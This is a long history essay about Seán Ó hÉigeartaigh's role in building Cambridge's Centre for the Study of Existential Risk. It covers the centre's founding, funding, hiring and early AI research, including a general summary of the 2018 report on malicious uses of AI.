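# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the building of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

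## What was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and how did Ó hÉigeartaigh come to run it?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) belongs to Cambridge University, and its staff study threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Three people founded it in 2012: Huw Price, a philosopher; Martin Rees, a cosmologist and the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found Skype. They had the university's backing and soon a good deal of press attention, but nobody to do the daily work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training who was then managing a similar institute at Oxford, gradually took on that job. He became CSER's first executive director, responsible for its strategy, funding, recruitment and management. Much of the evidence about those years comes from his own posts, interviews and CV.

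### What counts as an existential risk

In an interview from about 2017 for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh defined an existential risk as a threat that might wipe out humanity, or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". The second part of the definition includes disasters that people survive, and he gave the example of a nuclear war that leaves survivors on a planet where they would struggle to rebuild civilisation.

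Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers very large worldwide harm, whether or not it could end humanity. A pandemic from an engineered virus might kill millions without threatening the species. Price told the same interviewer that he did not want researchers to divide their work along this line, because the questions on either side are so similar. He still kept the narrower category because of an argument he credited to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. People asked to compare a disease that kills 98 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody will see a small difference. Price thought they were wrong, because the deaths of the last two per cent would also prevent every later generation, possibly many billions of people, from existing.

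The founders began with a narrower focus than this definition requires. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay, Price (2013) described existential risks as roughly those that are "our fault", meaning they arise from human technologies. He knew this left out asteroids and volcanoes, but he argued that scientists had studied those dangers comparatively well and that they were arguably minor beside the technological ones, where most of the uncertainty lay.

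Ó hÉigeartaigh later noted that some 65 million years have passed since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and about 70,000 since a volcanic eruption nearly wiped out humans. The recent change is in human power over the planet. Rees told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that this century is different because there are more people, each demanding more energy and resources, and because new technologies let a handful of individuals cause a global disaster "by error or by terror".

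Later research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked, supported one half of this argument. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that three researchers there used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humans extinct, and made a strong case that the man-made risk is higher. How much higher is uncertain. Asked about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, Price put the risk from each this century between zero and ten per cent, but called that a rough guess and said he was a philosopher, not an expert.

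### The taxi, the website and the launch

Price and Tallinn met in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi to a conference dinner. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the dangers of AI seriously, and that he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. In the University of Cambridge's launch article, Price added that Tallinn felt this in his "pessimistic moments". Price already knew the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines start improving themselves and leave humans behind, but he had never met anyone from the software business who found it so pressing.

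Price came away less gloomy than Tallinn but still worried, for reasons he explained in his essay. Human intelligence accounts for the success of the species, but it is a product of biological accident, down to the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Technology will probably get around these biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities, and Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change well.

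At the time of the taxi ride, Price was about to move to Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. He already knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College and had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003. Price thought he might be useful to Rees and Tallinn as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists". According to Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that the three could meet, and at that meeting they agreed to set up a centre. Tallinn was worried about AI, but Rees, whose work dealt mostly with biotechnology, helped widen the project's scope early on to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

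The website went up in June 2012 under the name "The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reproduced the founders' statement, which still described a research centre at Cambridge as an aim. The founders planned to write a prospectus over the following months and invited offers of help. The BBC and other outlets covered the public launch that November, but the university's own article still referred to a proposal for a new centre.

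At its launch, CSER had no premises, staff or long-term funding, and its founders all had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that universities don't simply hand over money once famous people put their names to a centre, though outsiders often imagine they do. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, repeated a verdict from that April, before the website existed, that good people were involved but the "expected output depends hugely on who they pick to run the thing".

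### An advisory board against "flakiness"

The founders used their contacts to recruit advisers, and the statement of June 2012 already listed eight. Three were at Cambridge, including David Spiegelhalter, the university's professor of the public understanding of risk. The five from outside included the Harvard geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had founded FHI. Stephen Hawking joined later.

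Price told Hebden that he and his colleagues had "deliberately built" a board of extremely well-respected people to counter "any perception of flakiness". He granted in the University of Cambridge's article that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, but he argued that if a risk was real, it became more dangerous when scholars avoided it for fear of looking foolish. Cambridge's name and a board of eminent scientists would let them work on the subject without that fear.

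By 2015 Price believed the plan was succeeding. He said AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, probably had a lot to do with it too. The board was also useful because CSER's staff wanted to influence policy as well as publish, and well-connected advisers could introduce them to people in government and industry. But the board members were busy and distinguished people, and someone else had to fill in the grant applications.

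### A geneticist in management

Ó hÉigeartaigh studied human genetics at Trinity College Dublin, took a postgraduate diploma in statistics, and stayed for a doctorate in genome evolution, which he received in June 2012. His research was largely computational and included work on SearchDOGS, software that compares matching stretches of DNA in related species to find genes that earlier researchers had missed. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a university biography from the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment, credits the software with discovering more than a thousand such genes in yeasts.

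He had moved to Oxford before he formally received his doctorate. From September 2011 he managed a research programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom directed alongside FHI in the same offices. Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to work on large questions about humanity's future, including existential risk, and for years it had only three salaried researchers besides him. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work there covered staff, budgets, fundraising and events. He said in 2014 that one of his main aims was to take over management and meetings with funders so that Bostrom could think and write.

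Ó hÉigeartaigh claims in his *Curriculum Vitae* that between 2011 and 2015 he increased FHI's staff from 5 to 16 full-time people and more than doubled its budget. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) records figures consistent with this, 12 people on FHI's payroll and an annual budget of about £700,000, but they also came from Ó hÉigeartaigh. Nick Beckstead, who recorded them, worked at FHI himself and warned readers of possible bias.

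It is hard to say how much of FHI's growth was due to Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to Sandberg, FHI secured a £1.2 million programme from the Oxford Martin School in 2011, the year Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, so money that others had won probably funded some of the early hiring. But he did help set up a later £0.9 million research partnership with the reinsurance company Amlin. By 2013 he was one of very few people who had run a small institute devoted to existential risk through a period of fast growth.

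### How the job became his

After the November 2012 launch, Price approached FHI about applying for research money together, and they sent a first joint bid to the European Research Council in January 2013. Although FHI was part of a rival university, it gave the founding of CSER the highest priority, so it lent the new centre its own manager. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, FHI's staff valued the research that a second centre would do, expected a high-profile centre at Cambridge to raise the standing of the whole field, and thought that figures such as Rees and Price could reach politicians and the public.

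The sources give several different dates for his appointment, and most of them are right about something:

- **November 2012.** Hebden wrote that CSER brought him on board in this month. It is better read as the start of his involvement, since Price approached FHI only after the launch and there was as yet no post to fill.
- **August 2013.** He became acting manager, for an expected 6 to 12 months. Part of a seed gift from Tallinn bought a fraction of his time from FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, signed with two titles, one for each university.
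- **April 2014.** Beckstead found him in the middle of moving from 30 per cent of his time at CSER to 80 per cent, with the remaining 20 per cent at FHI. The plan was for him to move to Cambridge and work there four days a week.
- **October 2014.** This is the date on his CV for the title of executive director. He kept his FHI post until April 2015, and for some months he held both jobs.
- **Autumn 2015.** In *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, he told supporters that he had left FHI and was now CSER's full-time executive director.

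Another Cambridge biography, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, fairly summarises this by saying that he led CSER's establishment, with its founders, from 2013 to 2015. For most of the period in which he built CSER, he worked on it part-time from another university. Anders Sandberg, an FHI colleague, called him "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus". More importantly, Sandberg also wrote that he was "instrumental in making it real", which is testimony from someone other than Ó hÉigeartaigh himself.

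### Who did what

When Ó hÉigeartaigh posted his update on LessWrong, one reader found it strange that the organisers could not put in some of their own money or time. He replied that Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, dealing with the university, meeting funders and policymakers, helping with applications and speaking to the press. Tallinn had given the seed money, was making introductions, and had even been helping to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh meant to end most of Tallinn's work on the website, because he thought someone with Tallinn's earning power and influence had better things to do. He also thought Price and Rees should not spend their time answering the general email account or dealing with bureaucracy. "Better to have someone like me" do the legwork, he wrote, and leave the founders to make the connections he could not.

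There were also reasons for the founders not to pay for everything themselves. Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was already supporting several other organisations. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that money from respected academic funders would make CSER look more reputable than money from its own organisers would. The same concern for respectability had shaped the advisory board. Seeking money from these funders meant he had many forms to fill in.

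The founders remained the centre's public face. Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) made the case for it in *Existential Risk*, a public lecture in Cambridge that February. Rees also organised two workshops for senior scientists and policymakers. He believed Cambridge's main asset was its "convening power", the ability to bring the best experts together to sort the real dangers from the science fiction.

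Price's role took longer to settle. In April 2014 he was leading the project on top of his professorship, and the plan was to hire a full-time director once there was money. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the right person to be hard to find, and thought Price could probably fill the gap for three years. In the end the two men divided the work. By autumn 2015 Price was academic director, with half his time funded for CSER and the rest committed to the Philosophy Faculty, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the centre as executive director. Price described his role as that of an "enabler". He said he was not a specialist in any of the sciences concerned, and that his job was to help create the academic communities needed to study them.

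From the summer of 2013, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an interdisciplinary centre at Cambridge, hosted CSER. CRASSH offered logistical support, and one of its administrators spent a small part of the working week on CSER. With a host in place, Ó hÉigeartaigh felt able to call CSER's establishment official. A physical centre took longer. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that CSER "isn't really there", at least as a place, and that October the University of Cambridge (2015) was advertising CSER's new research posts from within CRASSH.

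## How did he find the money and the researchers?

### The European bid

CSER's founders first hoped to pay for everything with one large academic grant. Their January 2013 bid to the European Research Council, "A New Science of Existential Risk", proposed a five-year research programme at Cambridge, with joint work at FHI, under four lead investigators: Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and the ethics of future generations. By August the bid had passed two rounds of assessment. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that if the bid succeeded, CSER could expect to be hiring a full research team the following spring.

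The bid failed in the final round. Ó hÉigeartaigh told readers of LessWrong that the reviewers had ranked it very highly but it was "always a long shot", because he and his colleagues wanted a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn was also rated highly but not funded. He decided to try charitable foundations next, and thought he could reuse much of the material.

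He did not say publicly how much the European bid had asked for. But in April 2014 he told Beckstead that CSER would need about £5 million to do the work described in a large recent application, probably the European bid.

### Small gifts, and how to stretch them

In the meantime CSER relied on donations. By April 2014 it had spent some of Tallinn's £60,000 seed gift on Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel, the website, workshops and a little administrative help. CSER announced two more donors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and gave to the causes his research suggested were most important, and Victoria Elenowitz, who managed an investment fund in New York. It did not publish the amounts. A further £24,000, which may have come from them, paid for Ó hÉigeartaigh's extra days at CSER.

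CSER had also secured a pledge of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last for three years. This was not quite enough to employ a researcher. At FHI a researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, pension, rent and bare essentials, and about £77,000 once Ó hÉigeartaigh included travel, workshops and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. He wanted to raise another £20,000 a year so that CSER could hire a postdoc, a researcher with a doctorate on a fixed-term contract. A donor who gave £20,000 would then be helping to fund a £70,000 researcher, three and a half times what the gift could buy alone. This reasoning holds only if nobody else would have given the £20,000, but in the spring of 2014 CSER had few other people to ask.

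Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that CSER's seed money and donations, though small, could also help it win a large grant. One foundation had expressed interest in CSER but typically paid only half the cost of a project. If CSER could count the seed money and donations as the other half for the first year, he thought this might be the most direct route to a full launch.

He gave Beckstead three levels of funding and said what each would buy:

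| Amount | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Add £20,000 a year to the pledge and hire a postdoc; hire an assistant project manager for a year (£25,000 to £35,000); hold more workshops and pay for travel (£10,000 to £20,000 a year) |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Employ a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
| About £5 million | Employ a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator |

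Ó hÉigeartaigh was lukewarm about the cheapest option, a single postdoc working for a few years, because he thought it would be a poor test of whether the centre could succeed. He wanted to get near the middle level, with a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of postdocs. At the top level, he expected some trouble finding the last four or five postdocs. He was already preparing an application to "a major foundation" for £1.5 million, which he planned to submit at the end of May 2014, and expected an answer that November.

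### The grants that came through

About a year later, Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV listed four current grants, with him as a co-investigator on each. Three of the grant titles include the phrase "extreme technological risk", CSER's term for catastrophic or existential risk from new technology.

- **Managing Extreme Technological Risk(s), £1.8 million.** This was CSER's core project, to develop a method for managing the risks of emerging technologies.
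- **Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, £0.8 million.** This money came from several funders and paid for complementary work on particular high-impact technologies.
- **Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment, £0.3 million.**
- **Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy, £1 million.** CSER shared this one with Oxford.

Without the shared grant the total is £2.9 million, well above his middle level and well below his top one. On the same CV he claims to have led successful fundraising worth "over £6 million" since January 2013. That figure covers academic, philanthropic and industry money for research on emerging risks and related topics, and for most of the period he was also raising money for FHI, so it is not a figure for CSER's income.

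The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the core project. It records an award of $2,744,668 to Price for the three years from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, which was about £1.8 million at 2015 exchange rates and so matches the CV. The award probably came from a revised version of the £1.5 million application of 2014, which was also to a foundation and of similar size. Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the middle level as a "pilot phase" lasting three years with four postdocs, and the Templeton grant lasted three years and paid for five. The foundation also later referred to the project as a pilot. However, the award was £300,000 larger than the planned request, and the project started almost a year after he had expected an answer. He did not name the foundation in 2014, so the award could also have come from a separate bid.

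In his interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Ó hÉigeartaigh called Templeton's support "absolutely central". He said traditional funders do not easily pay for such far-reaching ideas, and that interdisciplinary research, though many people approve of it, has not really taken hold among research funders. The interview was for a series about the foundation's own grants, so some praise was to be expected. But Templeton did provide well over half of that £2.9 million, and he used its project as a core to which he could add researchers on synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy with money from elsewhere.

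His explanation for the earlier failures is only partly convincing. In August 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), the European Research Council gave Bostrom €2 million to look for something better than the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid activities that might do serious harm, even when the evidence is incomplete. So the council was willing to fund work on catastrophic risk by one of the four investigators whose bid it had rejected. Bostrom's project was narrower and probably much cheaper, and he could build on recent work in decision theory. The size and breadth of CSER's bid may have hurt it more than its subject did. FHI was also getting over 80 per cent of its money from academic and industry funders in 2014.

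### An open call, and an objection to it

CSER began recruiting in April 2015, when Hebden reported that it had enough money for three postdocs. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh invited applications for up to four posts. Applicants had until 24 April to send a proposal of up to 1,500 words on what their skills could contribute. Three projects were ready to start: the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk, with Dasgupta; horizon-scanning (structured ways of spotting new technologies and risks early), with the conservation biologist William Sutherland; and responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. CSER would also consider other projects that suited its aims.

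A LessWrong user called leplen could not work out who was supposed to apply. The three named supervisors were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, and leplen could not see what those fields had in common, which journals the postdocs would publish in, or what jobs they could get two years later.

Leplen's sharper point was about supervision. A postdoc on one of the three ready projects would work for one professor in a well-defined discipline, as is usual in academia. A postdoc who came with their own idea might find no expert in their field at the centre, and end up either helping with other people's projects or having to start a new line of research alone. Applicants to an older centre could guess which was more likely from its list of publications, but CSER did not have one yet. Leplen was reluctant to write a three-page proposal for readers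 who might only wonder why they had received it.

Price replied, through Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the three supervisors wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies. Price did not want to list the eligible fields, because some applicants would have ideas that CSER had not thought of. He expected most postdocs to publish in the journals of their home disciplines and build careers there, which would introduce the subject to colleagues who had never considered it.

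Ó hÉigeartaigh said he would arrange supervision case by case, and described an arrangement he had tried the year before. A candidate wanted to study the extreme risks of sulphate aerosol geoengineering (putting reflective particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet) and the social and policy questions it raises. CSER could supervise the policy work but not the climate science, so Ó hÉigeartaigh found a specialist to advise the candidate and host him in Germany for part of the project. The funder turned the proposal down. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that if CSER could not support somebody properly, that might be a good reason not to hire them yet. He also offered to read half a page from anyone unsure about applying. Leplen said this made the job sound "much more attractive". Ryan Carey, who was helping CSER on a casual basis, agreed that future advertisements should be more specific.

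### Finding people who had never heard of the field

To find researchers, Ó hÉigeartaigh used the advisers' contacts and the standard academic job boards, and emailed the top 10 or 20 departments in the most relevant fields. He also wrote to small specialist centres that did good work on risk, foresight or security but had no connection with existential risk, asked them to recommend people, and followed up the recommendations. Several experts, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, put him in touch with the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting research group, whose members suggested further centres. Eventually he reached the director of an Australian centre for biosecurity risk analysis that he had never heard of, and one of its staff sent a very good application.

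By his account, the ten best applicants came in roughly equal numbers from three places: people already in the existential risk community, job boards and departmental emails, and specialist networks outside the field. If that is right, advertising only on the community's usual websites and mailing lists would have missed about two thirds of them. The method took a lot of work, and he did not expect to have time to repeat it on the same scale.

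CSER made three appointments from this round, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought all three were new to existential risk:

- **Shahar Avin** came from Google in September 2015, with a background in the philosophy of science.
- **Yang Liu** came from Columbia University that autumn, to work on decision theory as it relates to AI.
- **Bonnie Wintle** was to arrive in February 2016 and lead the horizon-scanning. She came from the Australian biosecurity centre, so she was very likely the applicant he had found through the chain of recommendations.

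Only Wintle's post matched one of the three ready projects. The open call had brought in two researchers whose projects CSER had not specified in advance, and Avin spent his first months sketching several possible projects. That autumn, CSER advertised the posts on evaluation and responsible innovation again, now with Templeton money. This second call was much closer to what leplen had wanted, with four defined jobs: those two, one on extreme risk and the culture of science, and an academic project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted mostly people with doctorates because CSER was building an academic reputation inside a traditional university.

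In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), he reported that the centre had grown from 1 researcher to 8 between September 2015 and August 2016. The update lists seven people besides the two directors, so he may also have been counting Tatsuya Amano, an environmental researcher due to start in September. The four newcomers on the list were Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biotechnology governance; Julius Weitzdörfer, a lawyer; Simon Beard, who worked on the ethics of future generations; and Adrian Currie, who studied the culture of science.

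Larks, a pseudonymous donor who compares organisations in the field each year, wrote in *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* in December 2016 that CSER had "apparently" had trouble hiring, and wondered whether a second centre in the same city would have the same trouble. Ó hÉigeartaigh remembered the 2015 applicants as strong, including some rejected candidates he would usually have thought excellent. But he refused to say that the field had enough talented people, and he expected the next hires at CSER and FHI to shrink the pool of candidates. It seems that CSER could find good people when he put months of work into looking for them.

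### Research money without anyone to run the research

In the summer of 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh named two weaknesses. The first was a shortage of operations staff to manage projects, raise money, handle communications and do administration. Most of CSER's grants did not allow it to hire for these jobs, so they added researchers without paying for the staff to support them.

In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted an assistant because CSER was getting more opportunities than it had time to take up, and in autumn 2015 he called the project manager's post the centre's biggest bottleneck. Rhodes took on project management alongside her research, but by summer 2016 he was looking for a further project manager and an administrator. He was also helping to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a £10 million AI research centre that grew out of CSER. He apologised to supporters for communicating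 so poorly during the year, which he blamed on his workload.

For the same reason, he valued unrestricted donations much more than their size would suggest. He could spend them on a timely workshop, a promising doctoral student or a contribution that would make a grant application more likely to succeed. He had described this last tactic to Beckstead two years earlier.

### The 2018 deadline

The second weakness, he wrote, was that without new grants CSER's overall funding would end in September 2018, the same month as the Templeton project. He therefore planned to slow the centre's expansion and spend the next two years raising money for the period after that. The first grants had leaned towards philosophy and the social sciences, partly because of who led the centre, and he hoped that later ones would let him hire more scientists and technologists.

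He seems to have gained some time before the deadline arrived. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (December 2017), Larks put CSER's annual budget at around £750,000 and understood that its grants would last until 2019.

Some of CSER's long-term funding came from Cambridge. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) records £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salary costs, more than the trustees gave to all the other departments and projects on the list combined. This is good independent evidence that CSER was well regarded at Cambridge by then. But the grant averaged about £134,000 a year, less than a fifth of the budget Larks had reported, and the trust usually required recipients to find matching funds.

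In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced that philanthropists and foundations had supplied the matching funds. They thanked the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. With the matching funds and other new and renewed grants, CSER could continue and expand its research from 2019 to 2024. By the time of the announcement, Rhodes had taken over as executive director and Ó hÉigeartaigh had become co-director.

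Templeton also resumed its funding after a gap of 14 months. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a second project, under Rees, which built on the first and ran from December 2019 to November 2022. CSER took longer to find the money for the full-time director it had hoped to hire in 2014. According to *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's entry for a $1 million grant to CSER, the institute's support allowed the centre to pay for a director's post for five years, and Matthew Connelly was to take it up in July 2023.

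## What did the centre set out to do about artificial intelligence?

### Winning over the engineers

Around 2017 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that AI was "something of an x factor". He thought the systems of the day were too weak to cause a global catastrophe, but progress was fast, and the systems of 20 to 50 years later might be very different. Nearly all AI was still narrow: each system could do only one kind of task. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts or make a cup of tea. General AI would pursue many different goals in unfamiliar surroundings. His example was a Mars rover that scientists could tell to look for something interesting, and that would then form hypotheses and run its own experiments.

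He worried about such a system even if its builders meant well. They would have to give it enough creativity to reach a difficult goal, and it might then reach the goal in ways they had not foreseen and did not want. He compared this with the way humans wipe out other species, mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else.

If the danger was decades away and would come from well-meaning engineers, CSER had time to win them over. In his summer 2016 update for CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, apart from specific research, the centre's main early aim was to build a community of scholars, companies and policymakers working on catastrophic risk. He wanted to learn from specialists in each field and to get them to take the risks more seriously.

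Ó hÉigeartaigh was careful not to sound like an opponent of artificial intelligence. He told Sergay that it would be "completely irresponsible" to talk only about risks, and that people who dwell on the *Terminator* films consider too few possibilities. In an online comment posted as sean o h, he compared CSER's role to that of airline safety analysts, arguing that society should no more accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe than passengers should accept a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

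### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014 to work on large-scale technological risks, held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guest list in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and several people, such as Bostrom, who had worried about AI for years. Participants discussed jobs, the law, when and how researchers might create human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion could really happen.

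FLI admitted no journalists and let nobody share another person's remarks without permission, so that the developers could talk candidly. This suited Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach, but the programme had no speakers from government, one of his three groups. They all came from universities or companies.

An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities. Its signatories, eventually thousands of them, called for AI that was "robust and beneficial". In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained why they had acted then. Deep learning and related methods had brought sudden progress in image and speech recognition and in self-driving cars, so effects on society that had seemed far away were now pressing. He thought engineers now had to ask how to build something so that it did the most good, as well as whether they could build it, and that lawyers, economists,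 policymakers and philosophers had to help them answer. He cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, as a warning about systems that nobody fully understands.

The signatories asked for research and did not ask anyone to slow down. This probably helped attract so many AI developers, but it also meant that signing committed them to very little.

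CSER's part in the conference is easy to overstate. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, apparently an earlier version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's article, names FLI and CSER as joint organisers, but the version he signed that February names only FLI. CSER (2017) also called FLI the organiser, while CSER's *About us* says only that the centre "helped organise" the event. FLI's own page credits Tallinn, FLI and CSER with funding and organisational support, and nobody from CSER's small staff appears among the seven local organisers.

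"Helped organise" seems about right for CSER's role in the conference. CSER still had no postdocs, and it contributed mostly contacts and money. Tallinn helped pay for the conference and gave a talk, CSER's advisers Tegmark and Russell sat on the scientific committee, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended. But Tallinn and Tegmark also belonged to FLI, so nobody can neatly divide the credit between the two organisations.

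### Going to the developers' own meetings

After Puerto Rico, CSER's staff raised the subject at conferences that AI researchers already attended. By the summer of 2016 they had presented papers and organised workshops at major meetings on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They were also helping to organise a workshop on AI, law and policy that December at NIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. CSER again had a supporting role, as the workshop was led by Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, and others. It made sense for a centre short of staff to use Weller's standing in the field, and machine learning researchers were more likely to attend a workshop led by a fellow researcher.

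Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also worked on professional standards and policy. He, Price and Sandberg took part in a workshop in The Hague on the long-term safety section of a major document on AI from the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the section would have been terrible without the safety researchers who worked on it. CSER had meanwhile begun to build links with the British government and, with FHI, the United Nations. In 2018, at the request of the House of Lords, it wrote briefs on the future impacts of AI, AI safety and methods of foresight. These briefs partly made up for the absence of officials in Puerto Rico.

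### What the researchers asked

CSER's AI research projects were at very different stages in 2016. The most advanced was Liu and Price's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. They had produced several papers, one of them under review at the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

One question they worked on was whether an agent that is still making up its mind can sensibly put a probability on its own choice. Some philosophers say no, because deliberating about an action "crowds out" predicting it. Liu and Price concluded in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, published in *Synthese*, that much of the disagreement was about words. The question matters for engineering because anyone who wants to design a machine that makes plans needs some account of how it should reason about its own future actions.

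A second group wanted to identify milestones in AI, so that people could tell how far the technology had come and what might come next. It brought together experts in machine learning, logic, neuroscience and cognition, and had one paper in progress. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, a later paper by Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, dealt with a related problem. A new system may score higher than an old one only because its makers used far more data, computing power and human labour. The paper argued that anyone measuring progress should count these resources as well as the score.

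The centre's work on technical safety and policy was still mostly at the planning stage. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to start research with Weller on technical safety. In his article on the open letter, he had listed problems of this kind: how to make systems transparent, check that they work as intended, protect them from hackers, and design limits that allow only safe actions.

He looked to Oxford for strategy and policy. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he had helped to develop the Strategic AI Research Centre, a collaboration between Oxford and Cambridge, in 2015. CSER also planned to study the governance of autonomous weapons with Cambridge's international lawyers, and "possibly" the risks where AI meets cybersecurity. One of the best-known reports CSER's staff helped to write was on a subject close to this last one.

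### A bigger sister

CFI, CSER's offshoot for AI research, opened in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years. That is £1 million a year, more than Larks's estimate of CSER's entire 2017 budget, although CFI had to share the money with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom, Murray Shanahan and Russell, who had all been in Puerto Rico, respectively led the work at those three universities.

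Much of CSER's planned work on AI could now be done at the better-funded CFI. In 2016 CSER was considering hiring one more AI postdoc, to work on either policy or milestones, if it found a suitable candidate. CFI was about to advertise five posts in Cambridge alone, covering technical safety, the mapping of AI progress, policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the two centres to work together on safety and policy, and planned to raise money for further safety projects through CFI. CFI also had interests outside CSER's remit, including the near-term effects of AI on society.

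Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that setting up CFI took up much of CSER's leadership's attention throughout 2016 and 2017, particularly his own. He was already short of people to manage CSER's projects. CFI was probably still a good use of his time if the aim was more AI research, but it was harder to justify for CSER's work on biotechnology and the environment, which gained little from the new centre.

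### How people might misuse AI

In February 2017 Avin and Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, ran a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. A year later, 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Brundage and Avin were the lead authors, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was a co-author. The report covers only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within about five years, so it leaves out machines that escape human control.

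Brundage, Avin and their colleagues mainly argued that AI could make attacks cheaper by doing work that would otherwise require skilled people. A criminal who wants to trick a particular person into opening a dangerous email must first research that person and then write something convincing. Because this takes skilled work, attackers have to choose between sending a few careful messages and sending many crude ones. With AI doing the research and writing, they could send many careful ones. Brundage, Avin and their colleagues expected cheaper attacks to lead to more attackers and more victims. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of drones that no human team could steer, or the deliberate exploitation of weaknesses in other people's AI systems.

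They applied this reasoning to digital security, physical security and politics, and wrote short fictional scenarios for each. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot. The robot joins others in a government ministry, starts sweeping, and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. The scenarios illustrate what could happen, but the report contains no probabilities.

In keeping with Ó hÉigeartaigh's usual approach, the report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers think about misuse before they publish. The second recommendation was more contentious, because AI researchers were used to publishing nearly everything. Brundage, Avin and their colleagues suggested that some results might need a risk assessment first, and that researchers might sometimes have to delay or limit publication. But openness also helps defenders,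 who need to know about a weakness before they can fix it, and the report did not settle which results should be restricted.

### The trouble with calling it a race

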